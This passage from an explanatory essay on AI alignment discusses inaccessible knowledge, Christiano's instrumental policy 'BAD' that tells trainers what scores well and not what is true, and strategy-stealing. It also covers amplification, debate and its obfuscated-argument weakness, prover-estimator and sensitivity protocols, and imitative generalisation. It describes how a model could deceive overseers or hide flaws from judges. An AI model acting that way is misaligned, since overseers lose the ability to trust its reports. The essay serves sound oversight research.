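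A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose it takes 10,000 extra bits to describe the translation and 500 to describe BAD's substitution. Suppose also that training treats each extra bit as making a policy half as likely before it sees any data. M* then starts 9,500 bits behind. If the trainer makes no mistakes, M* always gives the approved answer, while BAD assigns it a probability of 99%. Each question then favours M* by

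log₂(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits,

so M* needs about 655,000 questions to catch up. If BAD improves to 99.9%, M* needs about 6.6 million. In this example, a more capable model makes honesty harder to find. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, and nobody knows the two description lengths. If the translation were the shorter one, M* would start ahead.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) describes an approach that many researchers hope will work. Developers train a system to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the system buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. These researchers hope that answering honestly is natural enough for the system to learn in training, and that it will then also answer honestly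 when nobody else knows the answer. Christiano had talked with machine learning researchers for seven years, and his impression was that a large share of the optimists expected something like this to work.

He gives two reasons why it might fail. First, human answers contain predictable errors, and a policy that reproduces those errors scores better than one that corrects them. Second, a system that already predicts people for its job can reuse that ability to predict its trainer, but might have to build the translation from scratch. The pump maker's system, for example, has to predict customers and competitors, so it already has much of what BAD needs.

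*Introduction to inaccessible information* (2021), written in a training programme for alignment researchers under Hubinger's guidance, gives an example of a true explanation that looks wrong. A model predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. It could explain that Bob refuses ice cream on cold days and today is cold, but the true explanation is that he refuses it every third day and today is one of those days. A trainer would probably prefer the explanation about the weather, and so would train the model to give false explanations.

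Christiano suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another, so that an odd but true answer would not be penalised. This would reduce BAD's scoring advantage, but BAD might still have the advantage of being simpler. He said that the proposal had many problems and that he didn't know whether they could be solved.

### What would an honest answer contain?

Christiano also noted that reporting the truth directly should take slightly less computation than BAD, which seems to do unnecessary work because it has to find out what is true before working out what to say. If training favoured policies that run quickly, it might therefore favour M*. He saw no obvious way to use this, since training that always favoured the fastest policy over the simplest would probably produce less capable systems.

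A commenter doubted that the saving was real, because the instruction to answer honestly rarely determines a single answer. Someone who asks about the rival's finances could get a figure, a page of explanation or a list of caveats, all of them true. To choose a relevant and useful answer, M* also has to predict what the trainer wants. The commenter guessed that M* would usually still be faster, because it has fewer answers to choose from, but wasn't sure.

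This objection weakens the case for getting honesty from a preference for speed. It also makes honest and instrumental answers harder to tell apart, because M*, like BAD, needs a model of its listener. M* uses that model to choose among true statements, whereas BAD may use it to choose a false one. Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by asking questions with a fixed form of answer, such as whether the rival owes more than £20 million, but the manager would then have to know which questions to ask.

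Another commenter thought some inaccessible questions might have no answer. Perhaps there is no single fact about what Alice is really thinking, and the question comes from a simplified picture of the mind. On this view, people should want an AI that works out what is relevant and helpful to say rather than one that reports a hidden fact.

That may well be true of some questions about thoughts and feelings, so the argument shouldn't rest entirely on Alice. It is much less convincing for the other examples, because there is a fact about whether someone has taken control of a computer or whether the rival has signed a secret loan agreement. Training an AI to be helpful doesn't avoid the problem either, because the trainer would need to know the state of the computer to judge whether the answer had helped.

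Conversely, there can be a fact that people have no concept for. In *Introduction to inaccessible information*, Alice is coughing because of exotic nanobots, which the people asking about her have no concept of. A system that translates what it sees into human concepts before reasoning about it may answer that she is sick, which is true but leaves out what matters most. Christiano has argued that such gaps may be tolerable if people can still learn about the consequences, such as what the nanobots will do to Alice. A commenter on the introduction found most examples of inaccessible information odd because naming the missing fact already assumes that it fits human concepts.

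### How hidden knowledge becomes a safety problem

Christiano argues that inaccessible information is a danger as well as a missed opportunity for companies that can't use what their AI systems know. His argument starts from an idea he calls strategy-stealing, where "stealing" means copying. He described it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a similar strategy that would win them about as much influence. These people would want flexible influence, meaning resources and power that they can put to whatever use they later decide on.

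If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources and have aligned AI systems should be able to keep most of those resources. Suppose an unaligned system can follow a plan A that produces a vast number of paperclips. There should be a matching plan A* that gathers resources just as quickly and leads to human flourishing. People have to recognise A* to use it, so they are at a disadvantage if an AI system can learn that A leads to paperclips but nobody can train one to report that A* leads to flourishing.

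Christiano thinks this becomes a safety problem if three conditions hold.

**People care about inaccessible facts.** If life expectancy were accessible, someone who cared only about living a long time might ask an AI system which actions would extend their life. Most people also care about other things, such as whether others are actually happy and not just whether they say so. Christiano doubted that anyone could find one accessible quantity that captures everything people care about.

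**Inaccessible facts give a competitive advantage.** People might ask their AI systems only to keep them safe and gather resources for now, so that they don't have to judge the far future. They would still need to know which plan would leave them in a good position next year. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B tests, which try two versions on different customers and keep whichever scores better on some metric. The company would use up everything it didn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, customers would lose patience, research would stop, good people would refuse to work there, and regulators would step in.

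Competitors could make this worse. If the pump maker's system counts only accessible gains, a rival can offer it deals, such as a contract that gives away a trade secret, that look profitable but weaken the company in ways that are hard to see.

The example of the A/B-test company shows how ignoring hidden harms can ruin an organisation, but not how likely this is for people with good AI helpers. A manager who can consult 780 sub-answers takes far more into account than an A/B test does. The comparison works only if a superhuman business depends on facts that this manager would miss as completely as an A/B test misses staff morale. Christiano worried that it would, but he offered this as an intuition.

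One commenter proposed measuring someone's resources by how well they could achieve a wide range of goals, on average. Money and a good reputation would score highly because they help with almost anything. The commenter conceded that this average is inaccessible too, since nobody can observe how well the pump maker would have done at goals it never pursued. The average also leaves out some things people need, such as protection from manipulation while they decide what they want.

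**Some AI systems can plan with inaccessible facts.** A system can use a fact without reporting it. If developers reward a system for the money in a bank account, training strengthens whatever internal knowledge helps increase the balance, including hunches about Alice that the system could never put into words. Systems become dangerous when they use such knowledge to pursue a long-term goal that conflicts with human interests. This could be any long-term goal that the system can learn and that more influence would help it achieve.

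People need one particular quantity, human flourishing, to be accessible. Danger needs only some goal to be accessible, and it doesn't matter which. Suppose there are 100 possible long-term goals, one of them human flourishing, and each has an independent 5% chance of being accessible. The chance that flourishing is accessible is 5%, while the chance that at least one of the other 99 is accessible is

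1 − 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.994,

or 99.4%. The independence is doing much of the work here. If a single discovery would make all the goals accessible together, flourishing would be as likely to be accessible as anything else. The figure also isn't a probability of disaster, because someone would have to build a system with one of these goals, on purpose or by accident. Christiano left open how likely that was and how bad the result would be.

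It is also easier to build institutions around easily checked goals, and for different groups to cooperate in pursuing them. A firm that wants only a higher bank balance can train its AI system more easily and write simple contracts with its staff and partners.

### Would a better-informed overseer solve it?

Wei Dai had raised a related difficulty in the discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, meaning roughly that they keep their users informed and in control. But users make mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. A system that goes along with such mistakes should lose to one that doesn't. Wei Dai thought Christiano was treating users' preferences as narrow when he argued for safety and as broad when he argued for competitiveness.

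Christiano answered that he meant the preferences users would have on reflection, not what they would say if asked today. A user may not know which resources will be useful but still want the AI system to acquire the right ones. The system people deploy would learn from an even smarter amplified system, which would value resources using all the information that unaligned systems had about them.

This answer works only if amplification gives the overseer all that knowledge. In 2020 a reader asked whether preferences on reflection might be inaccessible too. Christiano agreed that they might, because they depend on how good the user's situation actually is. The pump maker's manager would prefer, on reflection, to buy whatever leaves the company strongest, but a system can't act on that preference if nobody can train it to report which purchase would do that.

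### Shah's doubt about the argument

Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's argument in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, found the idea important but deceptively hard to reason about. Shah often thought of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. That approach already assumes that human reasoning transfers well, so that someone who reasons soundly for an hour would still reason soundly after a thousand years. AI systems might well inherit this property. If so, Shah argued, the main risk is that a system applies its good reasoning to the wrong goal, which is the more familiar problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

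Shah's point helps with questions that careful thought can answer. A manager who reasons well about this year's contracts may also reason well about contracts ten years from now, and a system could learn to extend the same reasoning. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee honest reports, because BAD may reason perfectly about both Alice and its trainer and still say whatever scores best. Shah's version and Christiano's partly describe the same failure, since a system that follows BAD applies good reasoning to the goal of a high score.

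They differ more over what remains to be solved once a system has the right goal. If a person could reach all the important knowledge by thinking for long enough, a system that sincerely tried to help could do that thinking. But some intuitions come from experience with vast amounts of data, and more thinking wouldn't necessarily give the same intuitions to someone without that experience.

### Flint's case for design

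Flint drew a broader conclusion than Christiano did, taking Christiano's argument as a strong general case against relying on search to build sophisticated systems. In machine learning, developers define a large space of possible programs, write a test, and search for a program that passes it. This is an unusual way to make things. A chopstick factory, for example, doesn't have one department produce objects of random shapes and another only score them. Testing only a program's answers can't establish whether it is honest, so someone has to examine its internals and understand how it works.

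Christiano described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's approach as despairing and hoping to find some other way to build powerful AI. Flint thought this undervalued the alternative. People have designed aeroplanes, railways and microwave ovens by understanding how the parts work, with search playing at most a small role.

Christiano agreed that this was a reason for hope, but replied that search was far outperforming design in AI, and that there was no history of competitive designs to learn from. He was somewhat more optimistic about a future in which AI systems do the designing, because design could then use large amounts of computation, as search does. He preferred to prepare for the case where search continues to outperform design, and would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless.

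The comments partly support both of them. One reader summarised the history of AI as very clever people trying for a long time to build sophisticated systems without search, and not getting far until they used search on a huge scale. Another pointed out that the game-playing program MuZero is only somewhat better than AlphaZero, even though MuZero learns more of the structure that was designed by hand in AlphaZero. If the gap is that small in other areas, a partly designed system might be competitive.

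But a system with a fully understood design could still acquire hidden knowledge. Suppose engineers write a learning program, understand every line of it, and then let it read a book. The system now contains knowledge that nobody designed. Flint accepted this and distinguished the search that builds an AI system from the searches the system later runs for itself. A commenter who works on a readable, hand-written learning algorithm reported that the alignment problems, including inaccessible information, remained very hard in that setting.

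Design may therefore make it easier to see where a system stores knowledge without explaining what that knowledge means. Engineers would still benefit from seeing whether the system works out an answer from its beliefs about Alice or about the trainer. Christiano thought even a crude understanding of this might distinguish M* from BAD, but he knew of no concrete proposal for getting it.

Some people might not want a method that makes everything a model knows available to its owner, because it would also reveal what the model had inferred about other people. One commenter would be happy for a model to predict when they needed medical supplies, but not for anyone to be able to question it about the commenter's thoughts.

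### Christiano's verdict on amplification and debate

Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to be enough on its own to align increasingly capable systems. At some point there will be knowledge that amplification never produces. Distillation can pass on only what the amplified overseer outputs, so that knowledge never reaches the distilled model.

In the pump maker's case, suppose a model trained on a million old contracts can predict when a customer is about to leave. One of the 780 sub-questions of the takeover question is whether the rival's customers would stay. The people and model copies in the tree consider prices, complaints and contract dates, but they lack the contract model's predictive ability and may not be able to reproduce it through any sequence of steps. M₅ then learns the tree's answer, which is worse than the one the contract model could have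 used.

The tree could consult the contract model directly, but somebody would have to train it to answer truthfully, and it might follow BAD instead. Debate has a similar difficulty. A debater can use its intuitions about customers to choose what to argue, but the judge needs some reason to believe the conclusion. If the only reason is that the debater's intuitions have usually been right, the judge has to trust that they are right in this case too.

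When a reader asked for examples of knowledge that amplification would miss, Christiano replied that in one sense the only fact that matters is how well an action positions someone to flourish. That fact depends on others, such as which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether someone is manipulating the person asking. Those answers may depend on features inside a model that training kept only because they worked.

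He didn't think this problem was specific to amplification. He knew of no method that made real progress on it, at least in theory, and thought it might be the central difficulty of alignment. Amplification still dealt with some of the most obvious obstacles by giving the overseer more of the speed, size and experience of the systems being judged. He called it by far the best concrete strategy available to scale up, but saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look completely different and make most of amplification's details obsolete.

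Christiano also denied that the argument showed he had become more pessimistic. Until mid-2017 he had thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients, and around the end of that year he described much the same hard cases in writing. In July 2020 he published a proposed fix called learning the prior.

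In 2021 he still believed that avoiding the instrumental policy would take something like amplification combined with a repair of this kind. But he now thought the repair would sometimes need a neural network to translate between the model's internal representations and human language. Training that network would raise many of the same difficulties as the simple strategy of training on questions that people can answer.

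## Knowledge that cannot be put into steps or arguments

Suppose a model can predict which customers are about to leave. Amplification and debate can use that knowledge only if someone can break it into pieces that a person can follow. Researchers have argued since 2018 about how much knowledge can be broken down this way.

### Yudkowsky's challenge to amplification

In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote objections to Christiano's approach, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Christiano had described to him a huge system of people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment in which someone produces fluent Chinese by following rules without understanding the language.

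He doubted that the people's good values would carry over to the system. People can apply good judgement only to what they understand. If the system designs something that none of its members understands, they are like clerks working through a computer program by hand, whose decency has no effect on what the program does. In the pump maker's tree, a fraud spread over fifty innocent-looking sub-answers might never be seen by anyone who could give it a zero.

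Yudkowsky also doubted that such a system could be very capable. He asked how members who each know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. He chose this example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for someone to build it. If the members succeeded only by blindly carrying out the steps of another intelligent program, nobody would have a reason to trust that program.

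Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that a system made of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thought systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimisation inside them. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't optimise in those ways, combine them in ways that add ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without knowing it, and that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and proposed testing this on simple tasks where they expected different results.

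A copy of a current language model knows calculus from the start, which weakens half of Yudkowsky's objection. The other half still stands because the model learned calculus from data and not from the tree, so the people in the tree have no special reason to trust how it uses that knowledge.

He gave another example to show why the loop might stop producing improvements. Imagine a Go program that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Developers could train a copy to reproduce the result of a long run, then run the copy for longer still. AlphaGo kept improving in a similar loop because the rules of Go determined who had won. This program is trained only on its own evaluations, so it can't improve beyond that point. Amplification has the same limitation, so its results depend heavily on where human thinking would settle.

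The idea of exact imitation attracted Yudkowsky to the approach. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but that test can't detect whether the program also makes the computer's memory send out phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person wouldn't do such things. But Yudkowsky thought exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person. A Go program that scholars couldn't tell apart from the Japanese master Shusaku would be harder to build than one that could beat him. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He planned to rely on smarter overseers who could see some of the model's reasoning, and on methods for finding situations where a model would behave badly.

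Yudkowsky would have considered a method that ran twenty times slower than its rivals, but not one that ran a million times slower. Christiano was stricter and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

Ought, a research nonprofit, ran tests of the kind Christiano wanted, under the name "factored cognition". Each participant worked briefly on a small piece of a problem without seeing the whole, and passed on written questions, answers or notes. In some trials, programmers took short turns at a puzzle, working only from their predecessors' notes. These exploratory trials on small problems didn't settle whether people can divide up hard intellectual work.

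### Translation and sudden insight

Translation is a difficult case for amplification. Suppose the rival's most important contract is in Japanese, which the model reads fluently and the manager doesn't read at all. The people in the tree can look up each word, apply the rules of grammar and get most of the meaning. They will find it much harder to tell whether a phrase is a polite formality or a threat to end the contract. A fluent reader can tell from having seen similar phrases thousands of times, but no single example proves which it is.

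The tree could in principle repeat the learning by having each member read a few sentences and report on them. If the model learned from a billion sentences and a person spent ten seconds on each, answering this way would take about 1,400 working years.

Sudden insight also resists being split into steps, but it may be less of a problem. A mathematician may suddenly see which construction will prove a theorem and be unable to say where the idea came from. The imitation version of amplification would miss the idea unless someone in the tree happened to have it. But once the idea exists, people can check the proof line by line, so both debate and the approval version can reward it. Insights that are harder to check than a proof, such as a hunch that the rival's founder is ready to sell, are a bigger problem.

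### An argument whose flaw neither side can find

Debate seemed better suited to such knowledge, because the debaters can use their intuitions to decide where to look for mistakes. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with people playing the part of the models. Two people who knew some physics argued for different answers to a physics problem. The judges, whom Barnes recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, knew little physics. The debaters played to win, and when a dishonest trick worked, the researchers changed the rules and tried again. Barnes and Christiano describe several of these rule changes in *Debate update* (2020).

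| Dishonest trick | Rule that counters it |
|---|---|
| Dodging precise questions | Each side lists its claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Making true claims that add up to a false impression | A debater may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing the meaning of a word | The opponent may question an earlier copy of the debater |
| Returning to the same question for ever | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
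| Overstating a probability | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are |

The need for cross-examination (the rule about earlier copies) first arose in a question about melting icebergs. One debater switched the meaning of "the iceberg" between the ice alone and the ice with an air bubble inside it, depending on which suited the point in dispute.

A score that counts only wins can reward debaters for overstating probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a liar puts it at 99.99% while an honest opponent says 98%. The liar looks like the better forecaster 98% of the time. A logarithmic score instead rewards debaters according to the probability they gave to what turns out to be true. Under this score, the liar gains about 0.03 bits over the honest opponent when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 bits when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12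 bits.

Barnes and her colleagues then found a trick they couldn't counter, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. To build one, the liar picks a sub-claim that would support the false answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true even though the answer is false. The liar asserts this sub-claim, then defends it with another chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, either the liar is defending something true or it has made enough false assumptions for the false answer to follow.

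Suppose Alice wrongly argues that buying the rival will pay off. Her argument rests on 625 small claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows from experience that such purchases lose money, but he can only say that each claim has a 1 in 625 chance of being the false one, so each looks 99.84% likely to be true. If the judge checks 100 claims at random, there is an 84% chance that all 100 will be true. The judge would have to check 563 to have a 90% chance of finding the false one.

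Now suppose the purchase is a good one and all 625 claims are true. This time Bob is lying when he insists that there must be a mistake but it is too hard to find. The judge hears the same two positions as before, and 100 checks will again probably turn up nothing wrong. The judge could tell the two cases apart only by checking nearly all the claims, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

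The argument is hard to judge because it is fragile as well as long. If at least 63 of the 625 claims had to be false for the conclusion to be false, a judge who checked 22 claims at random would have about a 90% chance of finding a false one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A liar could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which. They don't expect this trick to fool anyone, because the honest debater could point out that checking the proof behind the quick test is much easier than finding the factors. Their physics examples are harder to dismiss.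 The honest arguments in these were also long, with around 30 claims when less than half the argument tree had been written out. In the honest trees they published, the debaters' largest disagreement over any bottom-level claim was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to side with the honest debater.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. In 2021, Barnes told AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, that the team had built and looked over a number of these arguments, but hadn't robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. She could sometimes tell that an argument in mechanics looked fishy, but thought she would have no such sense in quantum physics. A judge would usually lack that sense too. Despite the limited evidence, she was pessimistic, and said the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

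Amplification has a similar problem. If a person splits a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably, the tree of sub-questions may produce a wrong answer that no one can distinguish from a right one without working through the whole tree. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that any method of scalable oversight would probably run into this problem once models go beyond what people can reliably supervise.

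### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to find the false sub-claim. In this version, he only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice gets a starting reward if it matches Alice's answer.
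2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. The protocol draws a set of answers from these probabilities, works out what they imply for the question above, and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains if the earlier figure was off in the direction Alice named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
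4. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the protocol scores Bob's final probability against that verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice says that the purchase will pay off and supports this with five claims, all of which must be true for her conclusion to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the purchase has no chance of paying off, that exactly one claim is false, and that each claim has an 80% chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison in step 3.

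Alice then picks one of the five, says that 80% is too low, and a person checks it. The claim is true four times out of five, which earns Alice 0.2. Otherwise it is false, which costs Alice 0.8. The average gain is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

Calling the figure too high would also gain nothing on average. Alice gets no starting reward either, because Bob's first probability favoured "no". Training should therefore push Alice towards answering "no" in the first place.

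Alice could gain an advantage by knowing which claim was false and always picking a different one. The main theorem addresses this by showing that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with more computing power whose probabilities Alice can't tell apart from the truth, on average over many questions. The extra computing power could be large. The bound in the proof grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. That factor is 32,768 for five sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they would have to find a suitable Bob through training.

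### Why stability affects usefulness and not safety

The protocol can also reject true arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 claims, all true and all necessary. Bob lies and says that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one claim is false, and that each claim has a 99% chance of being true. Alice can pick any claim, say the figure is too low and be right, but this earns her only 0.01. Bob is penalised only for an error of one percentage point, even though he was completely wrong about the conclusion.

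The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the combined answer has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument with 100 necessary claims has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certain to be false. If two thirds of a set of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion needs only a majority, ρ is 4. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in a contradiction gains more than she lost to his earlier lies. The 2025 version defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 version corrects the error.

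Safety doesn't depend on stability because Bob's defence against a false argument works whether or not the argument is stable. If Alice uses an unstable argument for a false conclusion, Bob can spread the doubt about it across its claims, and Alice gains nothing. He can do the same when the conclusion is true. The protocol can't distinguish between these cases and rejects both, so the user may lose a correct answer but doesn't accept a false one.

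This could be a serious loss in subjects where long chains of reasoning are normal. The researchers suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The pump maker's repricing scheme might be usable if all its delicate parts were mathematical. It would still fail if it depended on a long chain of guesses about customers, but a careful manager might reject it for that reason anyway.

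### The protocol of October 2026

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the question and states an answer to each part. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity is above a fixed limit. Otherwise Bob picks one part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges a claim at the bottom. Bob only needs to understand how the parts support the conclusion and never has to estimate whether anything is true.

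Suppose Alice claims that most of the rival's 99 largest customers would stay after a takeover, and says that 66 would. If the main claim is false, at most 49 would stay, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A random pick from the 66 then has at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that only 50 would stay, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion. Bob would point this out, and Alice would lose without anyone checking a customer.

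If Alice's main answer is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving to another false claim. Over d rounds, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, this is 1 in 256, so about 590 debates would give a 90% chance of catching a lie. If each question had 99 parts, the full tree would have about 96 million questions at the bottom. But for the 625-claim argument for buying the rival, the protocol is no better than checking a bottom-level claim at random. Every split in that argument has five parts that must all be true, so ρ is 5 and the chance of catching the lie is 1 in 5⁴, or 1 in 625.

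Two of the guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question and not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In that older protocol, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which would probably make training less stable.

The proof that no protocol can do much better without further assumptions about human judgement also sets a minimum number of human answers. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, the number needed to settle the main question must grow in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, a judge needs at least 205 answers to be right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so better rules alone can't make it possible to check fragile arguments with only a few answers.

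### How far current models can debate

These theorems assume that a debate can continue for as many rounds as the argument has levels. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can't argue back and forth for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy and reasoning deteriorate. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. A hypothetical model that gets each turn right 90% of the time would get through four turns without a mistake 66% of the time, and through twenty turns 12% of the time.

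Short debates are also unlikely to show whether obfuscated arguments will be a problem, since they depend on the argument being too long to search. A good result from a two-turn debate is therefore weak evidence that debate would work with much more capable models. Irving, who co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, said there was still no good solution to the problem.

Irving is still much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. The two debated for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment, and spent part of the time on scalable oversight. Each began by stating beliefs he expected the other to reject, and the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky saying that current human institutions, or ones much like them, more or less could not align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

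### What a model learns from a million examples

Even a perfect protocol would need Alice to have an argument. The October 2026 theorem assumes that an honest Alice can split the question into parts and answer every part correctly. A model that predicts which customers will leave may answer the main question correctly but be unable to split it.

Barnes and Christiano suggest broadly two ways of knowing something: reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate checks the first kind. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and often trust those concepts because of experience. An honest debater may therefore have to invent an argument quite unlike its real reason for believing a claim, and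 may not be able to find the mistakes in that argument.

Barnes explained on AXRP how such knowledge would have to be defended in a debate. Alice would state how well a rule of thumb had worked on each half of the training data, and Bob would challenge whichever figure was wrong. Repeating this on the disputed half about twenty times would narrow a million old contracts to one that the manager could read. But to choose the right half each time, Bob would have to remember how the rule had performed on every part of the data. Neither debater remembers this, because a model that learns efficiently keeps the rule and discards the records.

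Random sampling would help with simple rules. If Alice claims that a rule gave the right answer for about 90% of past contracts and the company has kept the files, the manager can draw 100 contracts at random and count how many the rule got right. But a model's prediction of which customers will leave may combine thousands of weak patterns. If one of them raised accuracy from 90% to 90.1%, the manager would need about 350,000 contracts to measure accuracy precisely enough to see the difference. Someone would also have to put the pattern into words before anyone could test it.

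In the safety case described in the section on debate, Buhl and colleagues also concede that knowledge a model holds as heuristics may be hard to turn into deductive arguments. So the safety case could hold and the pump maker could still be unable to use the model's best predictions.

Barnes saw some reason for hope in the training itself. People often can't explain their intuitions, perhaps because they were never rewarded for keeping track of their reasons. Debate rewards models for explaining themselves, so they might learn to reason in ways that they and their judges can follow. But if explainable reasoning worked less well than the unexplained kind, a competitor that trained only for results would keep the advantage.

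Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on knowledge for which no argument is short or robust enough to check in this way. They concluded that developers would have to find either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot mistakes, or grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without proving it again in every case.

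## Proposals for recovering what the model knows

Amplification and debate may be unable to recover some of what the pump maker's contract model knows. On AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower. Breaking the question into simpler ones doesn't produce the answer, because somebody has to look at the tower. A model learns many such facts in training. An overseer who needs them has to get them from the training data or from the model itself, and researchers have tried both.

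### An overseer who knows everything the model knows

Christiano had earlier tried to define how much such an overseer would have to know. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), he calls a method of answering questions universal if it can always be better informed than the computation it oversees, while using only slightly more computing power. The method might be HCH or a debate, and the computation might be the contract model together with the training that produced it.

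Being better informed can't mean being closer to the truth on every question, because even true evidence sometimes moves a belief the wrong way. Christiano's test is whom an outsider would trust. Suppose the overseer thinks the rival owes £20 million, while the model behaves as if the figure were £35 million. An outsider who hears both figures should still expect about £20 million. If E stands for the outsider's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the model's, the condition is

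E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Whatever the outsider learns about the model's beliefs, the overseer's estimate remains the best guide.

This standard is demanding because the model's beliefs include anything an outside observer could reasonably infer from its behaviour, even if the model can't put it into words. The overseer also can't dismiss a prediction just because it is unexplained. If the rule behind the prediction has worked on a million contracts, the observer has good reason to trust it, so the overseer has to take it into account.

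If an overseer met the standard, the outsider would expect any attempt by the model to deceive the overseer to fail. But whether an overseer meets the standard depends on who the outsider is. A debate judged by the manager can't be universal from an accountant's point of view unless the accountant believes the manager knows everything the accountant knows.

Christiano thought a practical overseer might consult individual training examples, or train alongside the model and share its internal numbers. He didn't expect any of the versions he listed to be universal without another mechanism. In July 2020 he proposed learning the prior as an attempt to supply one.

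### Learning the prior

Several rules often fit a model's training data, and the model's architecture and training determine which one it follows on new cases. Christiano wanted human judgement to determine this instead. Barnes (2021) gave Christiano's method its later name in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* and explained it with an example involving photographs of dogs.

The people labelling the photographs know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. They have a set of photographs with correct labels, in which every husky is standing on snow. They want to label a second set, in which some huskies are standing on grass. Two rules fit the first set equally well:

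- A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
- A photograph shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white.

A neural network may well learn the second rule and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. A person would reject that rule because a breed's name describes the dog, not the ground.

Imitative generalisation brings this judgement into training by searching for a text Z, which here is a set of labelling instructions. The best text, Z*, is the one that maximises

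log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how likely a person thinks the instructions Z are to be right before seeing the labelled photographs. P(y | x, Z) is the probability a person would assign to the correct label y for photograph x, assuming Z is true. The sum covers every labelled photograph.

1. People judge how plausible different texts are. They also judge labels for single photographs while taking a particular text as given. Models learn to predict both kinds of judgement.
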